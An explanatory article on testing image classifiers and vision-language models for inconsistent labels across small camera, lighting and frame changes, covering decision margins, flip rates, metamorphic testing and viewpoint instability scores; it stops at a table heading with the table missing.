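# Finding and Using Inconsistent Object Identification to Test Vision Classifiers

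## How a classifier turns a scene into a label

A vision classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a name for the object in it, usually from a fixed list. Suppose a camera faces a white coffee mug, roughly level with the rim, and the classifier returns "coffee mug". If someone raises the camera slightly, the inside of the mug comes into view and the classifier returns "bucket". A person would call it a mug in both pictures. Raising the camera is a small scene change, which is a change in the camera, the light or the object's position that does not alter what people would call the object. An inconsistency occurs when one model gives the same object different labels under such changes. A test on unrelated photographs will not reveal inconsistencies because each mug appears only once. A robot or a car, however, receives a stream of slightly different views of the same object.

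*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) provides experimental support for the mug example. It presented software that places three-dimensional objects in artificial scenes and runs a classifier on the resulting pictures. The classifier was less accurate on a mug when the mug's interior was visible. The researchers suspected that mugs in the training photographs usually held coffee, so they filled the artificial mug with mixtures of coffee, water and milk. The label stayed the same across all mixtures for only 20.7% of viewpoints, and as they diluted the coffee, the answers shifted towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". The classifier already had difficulty with this mug, recognising it in 13.4% of pictures with a plain white background. The experiment links the label to what fills the visible interior, not to a camera step of any particular size.

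In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) started with 30 road-traffic objects in poses that a classifier labelled correctly, then changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that produced a wrong label was typically about 8° for forward or backward tilts and about 2 pixels for sideways shifts.

### Scores, labels and the decision margin

The classifier's input is a block of numbers. Azulay and Weiss (2018) note in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that many networks take an image of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces one score for each class on its list. The class with the highest score is the label.

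Programs often convert the scores z into positive numbers that add up to one, using the softmax formula

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The conversion keeps the order of the classes, so it never changes the label. People tend to read p as the model's confidence, but p can be high even when the label is wrong.

For testing, the more useful quantity is the decision margin: the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, a collection of 2,618 digital objects for testing classifiers, write it as

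y_c(θ) = z_c(θ) − max_{i≠c} z_i(θ),

where c is the correct class and θ describes the scene. A positive margin means a correct label and a negative one means an error. Here are invented scores for the mug from a classifier with only three classes:

| View | Coffee mug | Bucket | Pill bottle | Label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the rim | 6.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 | coffee mug | +0.9 |
| Camera slightly higher | 6.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 | bucket | −0.5 |
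| Level with the rim, lamp dimmed | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.0 | coffee mug | +0.9 |

When the camera rises, the score for "coffee mug" goes up, but the label becomes wrong because the score for "bucket" goes up more. When the lamp dims, every score falls by 2, so the margin stays the same. Tracking only the mug's score would be misleading in both cases. The label is the same at margins of +0.9 and +0.1, but the margin shows that the second view is much closer to an error. Search methods use that difference to choose where to look next.

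Scores have no common unit, so a margin of 0.9 may be large for one network and small for another. Galella and colleagues therefore rescaled the margins separately for each model-object pair before comparing models.

### The models and ImageNet

Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, or at least tested on it. In its usual form, ImageNet has more than a million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that these photographs came from Flickr and other search engines. A separate set of 50,000 photographs is used for evaluation. The classifier in the mug experiment, a small network by current standards, labels 69.8% of these correctly, and the best network in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) labels 89.3% correctly. Some of the remaining errors are due to problems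 with the labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, and estimates that 15% to 21% of the evaluation photographs show objects from several classes.

The models differ in how they turn pixels into scores. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the image and combines their responses layer by layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches (196 of them, for patches 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image) and computes relations between all the patches at once. Convolution has built into it that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object may appear anywhere in the frame, whereas a vision transformer has to learn most of this from its training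 images.

CLIP learned to match images with captions from 400 million image-caption pairs, according to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026). To use it as a classifier, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a coffee mug", and uses the similarity between the image and each text as that class's score. Chatbots that accept images write the object's name as text, so a tester may have a label but no scores. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels each box, so a small scene change can also make it miss the mug entirely.

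### Scene parameters and the image R(θ)

A list of numbers, called the scene parameters and written together as θ, can describe the scene from which an image is made. MAPS uses nine: four for the camera (direction around the object, height angle, distance and roll), three for the light (two angles and power) and two for the background colour. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) uses ten for the camera and eleven for each lamp, so a scene with four lamps takes 54 numbers. Alcorn and colleagues vary six, three for the object's rotation and three for its position, and hold everything else fixed.

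Let R be whatever turns the scene into a picture, and f the classifier. The image is then R(θ) and the label is f(R(θ)). If R is a real camera, the tester knows θ only roughly, and a passing cloud may change the light between two shots. R can also be a rendering program, which calculates the picture from a digital description of the scene. It usually takes the object's shape as a 3D mesh, a list of small flat triangles that form the surface. Alcorn and colleagues' traffic objects have 9,908 triangles on average. With a renderer, the tester can change one number in θ, keep the others fixed and repeat the test at will, but the pictures may not look quite like photographs.

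The mug's label should stay the same after every small scene change Δθ, which in this notation means f(R(θ + Δθ)) = f(R(θ)). Software testers call such a rule, which links the outputs for two related inputs, a metamorphic relation.

A small Δθ can cause a large change in the image. In the simplest case, the camera turns slightly on the spot. Shifman and Weiss (2024) explain in *Lost in Translation* that the whole picture then slides sideways, so a strip of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a new strip enters on the other. If the lens covers 50° across 224 pixels, a turn of about a quarter of a degree slides the picture by one pixel. One column of 224 pixels is then new, and each of the other 49,952 pixels takes its neighbour's previous value. This makes little difference on the smooth white side of the mug, but along the rim and the handle, a pixel that showed white china at 230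 on the 0 to 255 scale may now show dark table at 40.

Raising the camera shifts near objects further across the frame than distant ones, widens the opening of the mug from a line to an ellipse, and reveals surfaces that were out of sight. Moving a lamp can change the brightness of almost every pixel without moving any outlines.

Most of these changes don't alter the network's label. Shifman and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel in a realistic way, with a new column of pixels entering at the edge. The flip rate, which is the share of cases where the label changed, was about 2% for a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and for DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. It was between 5% and 6% for OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. These rates are low for a single shift, but a one-pixel shift is also about the mildest scene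 change there is.

### Scene changes, pixel noise and corruptions

Researchers have studied two other ways of changing an image for longer, and their results do not carry over to moving cameras without further evidence. The difference lies in where the change enters:

- A scene change alters the scene before the picture exists: f(R(θ + Δθ)).
- Pixel noise computed to fool a model is a pattern δ that someone adds to the finished picture: f(R(θ) + δ).
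- A corruption puts the finished picture through a general process K, such as blur or heavy JPEG compression: f(K(R(θ))).

To compute pixel noise, an attacker works out how to change each pixel to most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label, then shifts all the pixels slightly in those directions. The attacker usually keeps the noise invisible by capping its size, most commonly by limiting how far any colour value can change, often to only a few steps out of 255. This noise is tailored to one image and one model, and Alcorn and colleagues argue that such a pattern has almost no chance of arising in front of a real camera. A corruption such as blur, by contrast, is the same operation whichever classifier is used.

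The cap on noise cannot describe a camera move. Sliding the picture of the mug by one pixel changed a value at the rim by 190 steps, far beyond any cap that would keep noise invisible, yet the two pictures look alike. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) explains that having close pixel values is enough to make two images look alike, but isn't necessary. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports measurements for the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs. No image stayed within the usual caps after scaling, rotation and shifting that left it looking much the same to a person.

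Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give evidence that weakness to computed noise and weakness to random corruptions are two forms of one phenomenon, so progress on one should help with the other. Engstrom and colleagues, however, found that training networks to withstand pixel noise did not make them withstand small rotations and shifts, and that combining the two added up their damage. They rotated and shifted flat images that had already been taken, which is a simple substitute for rolling or turning the camera but cannot reveal hidden parts of an object, such as the inside of a mug.

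The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. For example, an out-of-focus camera produces blur, and one could count the focus setting as a scene parameter. The definition applies whether Δθ arises by accident or from a search for the worst case, since either way the result is a picture of a scene that could exist.

### The training distribution

A classifier learns from examples, so its errors may depend on how familiar an image is. The training distribution is the range of images from which the training data were drawn, together with how often each kind occurs. An image is inside the distribution if the same collection process could plausibly have produced it, and outside otherwise. People usually photograph mugs upright, from the side or slightly above, so a view from directly underneath is either rare in the distribution or outside it. For photographs from the web, nobody can say exactly where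 the distribution ends.

The answer also depends on the model, as *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows for image corruptions. Blurred photographs were once a fair test of how classifiers handle unfamiliar images, because the classifiers of the time were trained on clean ImageNet pictures. When a model is trained on hundreds of millions of web images, its training data already includes many with blur and compression damage, so a better score may mean only that the test resembles that data. The same caution applies to unusual views of objects.

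When Alcorn and colleagues placed their traffic objects in random positions and orientations, a standard ImageNet classifier correctly labeled only about 3% of the pictures of a typical object. They suggest that the training photographs may lack uncommon poses, or that the models may be fragile even around poses they were trained on. ImageNet alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because its distribution is unknown.

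Madan and colleagues avoided this problem by building the training distribution themselves. They drew camera and light parameters at random from fixed ranges, rendered about half a million training images, and tested only with parameters from the same ranges. Starting from correctly labelled images, an automatic search found a nearby image that the model mislabelled in 71% of cases for a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and in 85% of cases for a vision transformer. For the ResNet18, the average camera change was 1.83% of the available range. All these images were within the training distribution, so unfamiliar views cannot fully explain the errors.

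It is less certain how far the result extends to better classifiers. The objects had lost their normal colours and textures, and the convolutional networks labelled only about three quarters of fresh test images correctly, so an error was likely to be nearby. Madan and colleagues also found failures near real ImageNet photographs, for a ResNet18 and for CLIP, using a program that estimates how a photograph would look from a slightly different position. However, they could no longer be sure that these new pictures lay inside the distribution.

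## Measuring inconsistency between views of one object

One correct and one incorrect label for the same object show that a classifier can be inconsistent, but not how often this happens. To find out, a tester records the classifier's label for many views of the object and summarizes the labels as a single number. Testers can calculate this number in several ways, and two models that score the same on one measure can score very differently on another.

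### Four measures

Suppose a camera moves along an arc around a mug and stops at n positions. Let ℓ_k be the label the model returns at position k, and let y be the correct label. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy over views is the share of positions where the label is correct:

acc = (1/n) Σ_k 1[ℓ_k = y].

Pairwise disagreement compares every position with every other position and gives the share of pairs whose labels differ:

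dis = 2/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{j<k} 1[ℓ_j ≠ ℓ_k].

Flip rate compares each position only with the next one along the arc:

flip = 1/(n−1) · Σ_{k=1}^{n−1} 1[ℓ_k ≠ ℓ_{k+1}].

Worst-case accuracy gives credit for a position only if the model is correct there and at every position up to r steps away:

worst_r = (1/n) Σ_k min_{|j−k|≤r} 1[ℓ_j = y].

Both kinds of accuracy require the correct label y. Disagreement and flip rate use only the model's own answers.

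This example uses ten positions and three invented models. Model A labels the mug a bucket at positions 9 and 10, model B at positions 3 and 7, and model C at all ten. In the table, M stands for "coffee mug" and B for "bucket".

| Model | Labels at positions 1 to 10 | Accuracy | Pairwise disagreement | Flip rate | Worst-case accuracy (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | M M M M M M M M B B | 80% | 16/45 (36%) | 1/9 (11%) | 70% |
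| B | M M B M M M B M M M | 80% | 16/45 (36%) | 4/9 (44%) | 40% |
| C | B B B B B B B B B B | 0% | 0/45 | 0/9 | 0% |

Models A and B each have eight correct views and two wrong ones, so 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of views disagree. The order of the views does not affect this count. If a model's wrong views all have the same wrong label, the number of disagreeing pairs can be calculated from accuracy and gives no further information. If model A returned "pill bottle" at position 10, positions 9 and 10 would also disagree, raising the count to 17.

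The flip rate depends on order. Model A stops recognising the mug once, near the end of the arc, while model B stops recognising it and recovers twice. Worst-case accuracy also differs, because model A's errors are adjacent and make only one correct position count as wrong, while each of model B's errors does this to two. With r = 2, worst-case accuracy is 60% for A and 10% for B. If the neighbourhood is the whole arc, both score zero.

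These numbers also depend on how closely the tester spaces the views. Suppose the camera also stops halfway between each pair of positions, which makes 18 steps, and model A still changes its label once. Its flip rate drops from 11% to 6%. Closer spacing can make the same model look worse on worst-case accuracy, because adding views to a neighbourhood can lower that figure but never raise it. Neither figure means much without the spacing and the number of views.

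The names of the measures also vary between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-P, a collection of short sequences in which an ImageNet photograph gradually slides, tilts, brightens or otherwise changes. They call the share of pairs of neighbouring frames with different labels the "flip probability". Their "flip rate" is that share divided by the share for AlexNet, an older network. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, reports results for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, that correspond to a flip probability of 7.9% and a flip rate of 58.0%. Zhang also reports "classification consistency", the chance that two random shifts of one image get the same label, which is one minus a pairwise disagreement.

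### Testing without labels

Computing accuracy requires someone to supply the correct labels. These labels serve as a test oracle, which is any means of telling whether an output is correct. For many programs, a good oracle is hard to obtain or unavailable. Metamorphic testing instead checks a metamorphic relation, which should hold between the outputs for related inputs. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, explain this with a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sin(π + x) = −sin(x) for every x. The tester runs the program on 1.3, the source input, and on π + 1.3, the follow-up input. If the two outputs are not negatives of each other, the program has a fault.

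For a classifier, the source input can be one view of the mug and the follow-up input a view from slightly further along the arc. The two labels must match. The object doesn't have to be named in advance, but someone must check that both images show the same object and that people would give it the same name in both.

On the ten-position arc, this test raises one alarm for model A, four for model B and none for model C, even though model C is the worst of the three. The sine test has the same weakness, since a program that returns 0 for every input passes it (0 = −0).

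If the object has only one correct name, an alarm means that at least one of the two labels is wrong. It could be either one, or both. A model that returned "bucket" at positions 1 to 8 and "coffee mug" at 9 and 10 would have the same flip rate and disagreement as model A, but its accuracy would be 20%. A tester who took the most common label as the truth would mark the eight wrong labels as correct and the two correct labels as wrong.

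When a model answers differently on an original image and an altered copy, the mistake may be on the original. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model (a network that takes an image and text and answers in text), on multiple-choice questions about images. Sliding the images by a few pixels changed 694 answers from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so the mistake was on the original image in 47% of the cases where correctness changed.

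A tester can calculate a minimum number of errors without knowing the correct label. If only one label is correct, the model is right on at most the number of views that received its most frequent label. Models A and B each gave their most frequent label to eight of the ten views, so each made at least two errors, which is also the true number. Model C gave all ten views the same wrong label, so its minimum is zero even though it made ten errors.

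A metamorphic relation can also require the output to change. Tian and colleagues corrupted the object in a photograph and required the model to return a different label, or the same label with less certainty. In a second test, they left the object alone, corrupted the rest of the picture and required the label to stay the same. They then inspected the test failures by hand. For models that give one label per image, 64.1% of the failures from the first test and 96.4% of those from the second were genuine. Most of the false alarms came from poor annotations in the datasets.

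The first of these tests would catch model C if it were predicting "bucket" from the kitchen background, because the label would stay the same without the mug. It would not catch model C if the model mistook the mug itself for a bucket, and detecting that error takes at least a few correct labels. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) similarly concludes that, for robots that turn images and instructions into movements, effective testing combines metamorphic relations with direct checks that the robot has done its task.

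The method is most attractive where labels are scarce. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) applied it to the vision-language models CLIP and BLIP because labelled underwater images are few and expensive. A few image changes were enough to make both models give wrong predictions.

### Neighbouring video frames

Video is an easy source of small scene changes, since consecutive frames show the same scene a fraction of a second apart. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues (2021) built two test sets from existing video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. They took one random frame, the anchor, from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds each way).

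Even frames this close together can look different, for example when the camera turns. Four annotators therefore compared each neighbouring frame with its anchor. They rejected a pair if there was significant motion, if the background or blur had changed considerably, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time, because people can miss large changes when they look at a whole sequence. They kept 81% of the 71,660 pairs.

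The researchers then compared ordinary accuracy on the anchors with worst-case accuracy, which credits a model for a video only if it labels every accepted frame correctly. The labels are broad, with 30 classes in one set and 22 in the other, so a model that switches between two breeds of dog still counts as correct. These are the results for three of the 47 classifiers, in per cent:

| Model | ImageNet-Vid: anchor | ImageNet-Vid: worst frame | YouTube-BB: anchor | YouTube-BB: worst frame |
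|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-152, trained further on video frames | 84.8 | 70.2 | 92.9 | 84.7 |
| CLIP | 95.3 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 88.5 |

Across all the classifiers, the median drop was 16 points on the first set and 10 on the second. CLIP did far better than the rest, but in at least 6.1% of the ImageNet-Vid videos it labelled the anchor frame correctly and mislabelled a nearly identical one. Most of its errors must be concentrated in a small number of videos, because if each of 21 frames had an independent 4.7% chance of error, CLIP would have labelled every frame correctly in only about 36% of the videos, compared with the 89.2% observed.

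The size of the drop alone is a poor way to rank models. Shankar and colleagues trained one network on the worst frame in each neighbourhood, and its drop on ImageNet-Vid was only 6.4 points, about the same as CLIP's. But its accuracy on the anchors had fallen to 36.2%, which left much less room for a drop.

The frame pairs that annotators discarded for looking too different explain only a small part of the drop. Removing them reduced the ResNet-152's drop on ImageNet-Vid from 16.2 to 14.6 points. The researchers also judged video compression to be a minor cause, but it may matter more than they suggest, because the drop was only 10.2 points in a subset of 415 videos without one type of compressed frame.

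In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a less strict measure, the probability that a model is correct on a frame x′ given that it is correct on a neighbouring frame x, or P(f(x′) = y | f(x) = y). They reported much smaller drops. In the 2019 version of their paper, Shankar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the measure. Averages over frames do not show how errors are spread among videos. If ten videos of ten frames each contain ten errors in total, average accuracy is 90% however the errors are spread, but worst-case accuracy is 90% if they are all in one video and zero if there is one in each.

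Which figure matters depends on how the labels are used. Software that analyses a finished recording can smooth out an isolated error by looking at the frames before and after it. Shankar and colleagues point out that smoothing works less well on live video and causes a delay, so a car or a robot may have to act on a wrong label.

### Object detectors that miss different people

A detector can be inconsistent in where it locates objects as well as in how it labels them. Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors on the ImageNet-Vid frames using mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. Switching from the anchor to the worst neighbouring frame lowered their scores by 12.5 to 15.7 points. When the researchers ignored the class names and scored only the boxes, the scores still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points.

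Average accuracy can stay the same despite this kind of inconsistency. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) shows two street pictures taken 0.03 seconds apart, each with four people. The detector Mask-RCNN finds three of the four in both pictures, so its accuracy does not change. But it misses a woman in the first picture and a man in the second, although both people appear in both pictures.

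To measure this, a tester must know which person in one image is which person in the next. Tung and colleagues used videos from the Multiple Object Tracking Challenge, where every person keeps an identity number from frame to frame. Let G_i and G_j be the sets of objects present in images i and j. Let M_ij be the objects present in both images that the detector finds in i and misses in j, and M_ji those it finds in j and misses in i. The consistency of the pair is

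C_ij = (|G_i ∩ G_j| − |M_ij| − |M_ji|) / |G_i ∩ G_j|,

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. For the street pictures, four people appear in both images and each of the two sets M contains one person, so C = (4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The score for a video is the average of C over all pairs of adjacent frames. One minus this score is a flip rate for "found" and "missed", as long as each pair shares the same number of objects.

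The consistency of four detectors ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. Tung and colleagues relied on the high frame rate to keep neighbouring frames similar and, unlike Shankar and colleagues, had nobody screen the pairs, so some of the "missed" people may have stepped behind something. They also ignored any detection with a confidence below 0.7, so a person whose score drops from 0.71 to 0.69 counts as missed. A different threshold would give different figures.

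Consistency and accuracy did not always change in the same direction. When Tung and colleagues adjusted the brightness and contrast of the images, consistency rose slightly for all four detectors, by 0.1 to 0.4 points, but accuracy fell slightly for three of them. A noise-removing filter raised Mask-RCNN's accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered its consistency by 0.3. Most of these changes are very small, so they illustrate the difference between the two measures but are weak evidence of a trend. A detector that finds nothing in any frame is the equivalent of model C, scoring 0% for accuracy and 100% for consistency.

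### Vision-language models

Deciding whether two answers differ is harder when a model answers in its own words. In *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning*, Galliena, Rosa and colleagues (2026) sent a simulated robot through 3D scans of buildings and had vision-language models describe the objects it passed. From different positions, Qwen3-VL called the same piece of furniture a "sofa", a "couch" and an "armchair". A strict comparison of words would count two flips, but only the change to "armchair" identifies the object as a different kind of furniture.

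The researchers therefore converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. They then calculated the average similarity between descriptions of the same object, and five standard models scored between 52.6 and 60.2 out of 100. They measured accuracy the same way, by comparing a model's description with a human one. BLIP-2 was the most consistent of the five and the least accurate, while InternVL was the most accurate and the second least consistent. The differences are only a few points, so the exact order may not mean much, but consistency was clearly not a reliable guide to accuracy. These scores also differ from flip rates, because a description that adds a colour or a cushion can lower the similarity even if the name of the object stays the same.

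Galliena and colleagues' own model scored 89.4. It keeps a record of its earlier descriptions of each object and reads them before it writes a new one, which accounts for some of the agreement. Without the record, the score dropped to 52.1. In this experiment, the record also raised the descriptions' similarity to the human ones from 64.6 to 77.1, although a record like this could preserve an early mistake. In the earlier *Embodied Image Captioning*, Galliena, Apicella and colleagues (2025) had used disagreement between descriptions to steer the robot towards objects that needed another look.

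Other researchers avoid the problem of wording by restricting answers to a few options or a short phrase. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya did this in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), and also switched off the random sampling that chatbots normally use, which can produce different answers for the same image. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, on 560 images. Sliding an image sideways by up to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's. But at least one answer changed for 19% of the images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini.

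The second pair of figures is higher because each image was tested several times, giving its answer more chances to change. When Rosenfeld and colleagues shrank each image only once, both percentages were 8% for GPT-4o. Wani and colleagues found a similar pattern with the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, where sliding the image changed 6.2% of answers and affected 16.8% of images at least once. Their headline figure, that 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer, also includes tests in which they pasted misleading text over the picture, which is very different from moving a camera.

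Both groups compared each altered image with the original, not with its neighbour in a sequence, so these are not flip rates in the sense of the ten-position example. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) counts a flip only when an answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so it would not count a change from "bucket" to "pill bottle" for an image of a mug. After rotation, one of its models had 65 changes from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) finds flips even after slight changes in exposure, blur and compression. It defines a flip as a change from the model's original answer and tries to restore that answer, even if it was wrong.

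None of these experiments measures a flip rate for small camera steps around an object. In Galliena and colleagues' scans, distance, angle and occlusion can all change at once. The question-answering tests alter existing images, and many of their questions aren't about naming objects.

### Inaccuracy, low confidence and poor calibration

Inconsistency often comes with other problems, such as poor calibration, and is easy to confuse with them. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it returns. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the labels it returns with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Calibration describes a model over a large test set, so ten views of one object are not enough to establish it.

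In each of these invented cases, one problem occurs without the other three. The last column gives the model's accuracy on a large test set, counting only labels returned with the same confidence.

| Only problem | Labels on ten views | Accuracy on these views | Flips | Confidence | Accuracy at this confidence, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | "laptop" and "notebook" in turn, both accepted | 100% | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 97% |
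| Inaccuracy | "bucket" every time, for a mug | 0% | 0 of 9 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Low confidence | "coffee mug" every time | 100% | 0 of 9 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Poor calibration | "coffee mug" every time | 100% | 0 of 9 | 0.97 | 75% |

The first case depends on the tester accepting two names for one object. If only one name is correct, an inconsistent model must make at least one error, but its accuracy can still be high. For example, if the model mislabels only one of ten views, in the middle of the arc, its accuracy is 90% and its label flips twice. The second case is model C again. A well-calibrated model is wrong on 3% of the labels it returns with a confidence of 0.97, and ten of those errors could be on views of the same mug.

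Low confidence does not explain all flips, although a small change can easily flip the answer of a model that gives two labels similar probabilities. In an example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, shifting a picture of butterflies by two pixels changed the answer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from "yes" to "no". The probability swung widely as they shifted the picture, instead of staying near one half. Hendrycks and Dietterich built their measure on labels rather than probabilities because of differences in calibration.

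Even so, consistency is some evidence of accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers were more often correct when they stayed the same through every change, so testers can use inconsistency to rank unlabelled images. A network's internal features may change even when its label does not, so Wani and colleagues and *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) also measure how unstable those features are.

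Wani and colleagues also track the gap between the model's top two scores. Unlike the decision margin, this gap can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. If it shrinks from one view to the next, a flip may be close. But the gap is never negative, even when the model is wrong. If model C scores "bucket" at 7 and the correct answer, "coffee mug", at 4, with every other class lower, the gap is +3 and the decision margin is −3.

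## When a changed label is a fault in the model

A camera moves a few degrees around an object and the classifier's label changes. Before a tester can call this a fault in the model, four things have to be true:

1. A person could name the object from either picture alone.
2. The correct label is the same for both pictures.
3. The pictures are realistic, so a real camera in the same position would record much the same thing.
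4. Only one name on the model's list fits the object.

If any of these is false, the model may still have given a wrong label, but the cause may be the camera position, the rendering or the list of names.

A picture can meet one condition and fail another. A photograph of a painting taken exactly from the side is realistic, but it shows only a thin strip that nobody could name. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) describe the opposite case, a digitally altered image of a dog that looks very unrealistic but is still recognisable as an animal. They call a test image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it a label from the classifier's list. This definition covers only the first condition, because a valid image may show something other than what the tester intended.

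### A painting seen edge-on

An accidental viewpoint is a camera position that hides an object's shape. Suppose a painting is 100 cm wide and 3 cm thick, and a distant camera circles it. At an angle θ from the front, the painting looks about 100 cos θ + 3 sin θ centimetres wide. Moving the camera from 0° to 5° barely changes this width, from 100 cm to 99.9 cm. Moving it from 85° to 90° reduces the width from 11.7 cm to 3 cm and hides the painted surface.

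Both steps change the scene parameters by the same amount, but only the first is a small scene change, because a person who saw only the view after the second step would not call the object a painting. Someone who had just walked around the object would still know what it was, but a classifier that takes one image at a time cannot use earlier views.

A rendered scene can create the same problem when one object hides another. Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, render car interiors, question vision-language models about them and compare the answers with the scene parameters. They list partly hidden phones and luggage among the possible causes of failure. If the parameters place a suitcase on the back seat but the driver's body covers most of it, a model that misses the suitcase may have done as well as anyone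 could from that picture. 3DB, the testing software from the mug experiment, produces a map of which pixels belong to which object, so a tester can discard pictures that show too little of the object.

### The instability score

*Not all Views are Created Equal*, by Mateusz Michalkiewicz and colleagues, describes a way to find troublesome camera positions without any labels. It uses a model's features, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image before anything assigns a name. Let g(v) be the features of the picture taken from position v, and let N(v) be the set of camera positions within a fixed distance of v. The instability score is the average distance between the features at v and those at its neighbours:

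ins(v) = (1/|N(v)|) Σ_{u∈N(v)} d(g(v), g(u)).

The distance d is the cosine distance, d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b)/(‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction.

Here are invented distances for the painting, with one neighbour on each side:

| Camera angle | Distance to previous view | Distance to next view | Instability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85° | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 90° (edge-on) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
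| 95° | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The views at 85° and 95° also get raised scores, but only because they are next to the edge-on view. Michalkiewicz and colleagues therefore kept only the highest-scoring view in each neighbourhood when they collected examples of unstable views.

The images came from two collections. Amazon-Berkeley Objects (ABO) contains 8,200 digital models of household products in 103 categories, each rendered from 72 directions 5° apart, for a total of 590,400 views. Common Objects in 3D (CO3D) contains 1.5 million real images of about 19,000 objects, taken by people who walked around them with a camera.

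The nine models learned in different ways. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, while DINO, DINOv2 and MAE learned from images without labels. ConvNeXt and DeiT III learned to classify ImageNet photographs. DreamSim learned from people's judgements of which images look alike. The ninth was a vision transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method intended to help a network generalize to new images.

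For each model and collection, the researchers set the threshold at the 97th percentile of the scores. About 3% of views therefore count as unstable for every model, so the number of unstable views cannot show which model is better. The score also measures features, which can change even when the label does not.

The researchers then divided the unstable views into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar features. They looked at the pictures and found that the tighter group was mostly accidental viewpoints, while the other group included objects seen from behind or upside down. In the 2024 preprint, they called this second group "out-of-distribution", meaning rare or absent in the training data. In the version published at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025, they called it "other" viewpoints. The new name is safer because the grouping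 is based only on features, not on how often such views occur in the training data. The published supplement links some of these views to sudden changes in lighting, so the camera position is not always the cause.

To check the grouping, one human annotator labelled 1,000 views from ABO as accidental and 1,000 as non-accidental. The models' groups matched these labels for 78.3% of views on average, from 68.8% for CLIP to 88.2% for DINO. Guessing would match about half. When the researchers counted every unstable view as accidental, the average rose to 89.8%. This is a net gain of about 230 of the 2,000 views, so at least that many accidental views had been wrongly grouped as "unusual". Results for the "unusual" group may therefore partly reflect views that no one could recognise.

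The researchers also trained a simple program to predict from a single picture's features whether the view was unstable, which could help a tester who has no neighbouring views to compare. It was right for 82% to 97% of ABO views, depending on the model, and for 72% to 77% of CO3D views. These figures are useful only if the test had similar numbers of stable and unstable views, because on an ordinary sample a program that always answered "stable" would be right 97% of the time.

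### How CLIP does on each kind of view

CLIP's accuracy differs greatly between the three kinds of view. The table gives percentages for CLIP used in the ordinary way and for CLIP's features with one extra layer trained on other objects from the same collection.

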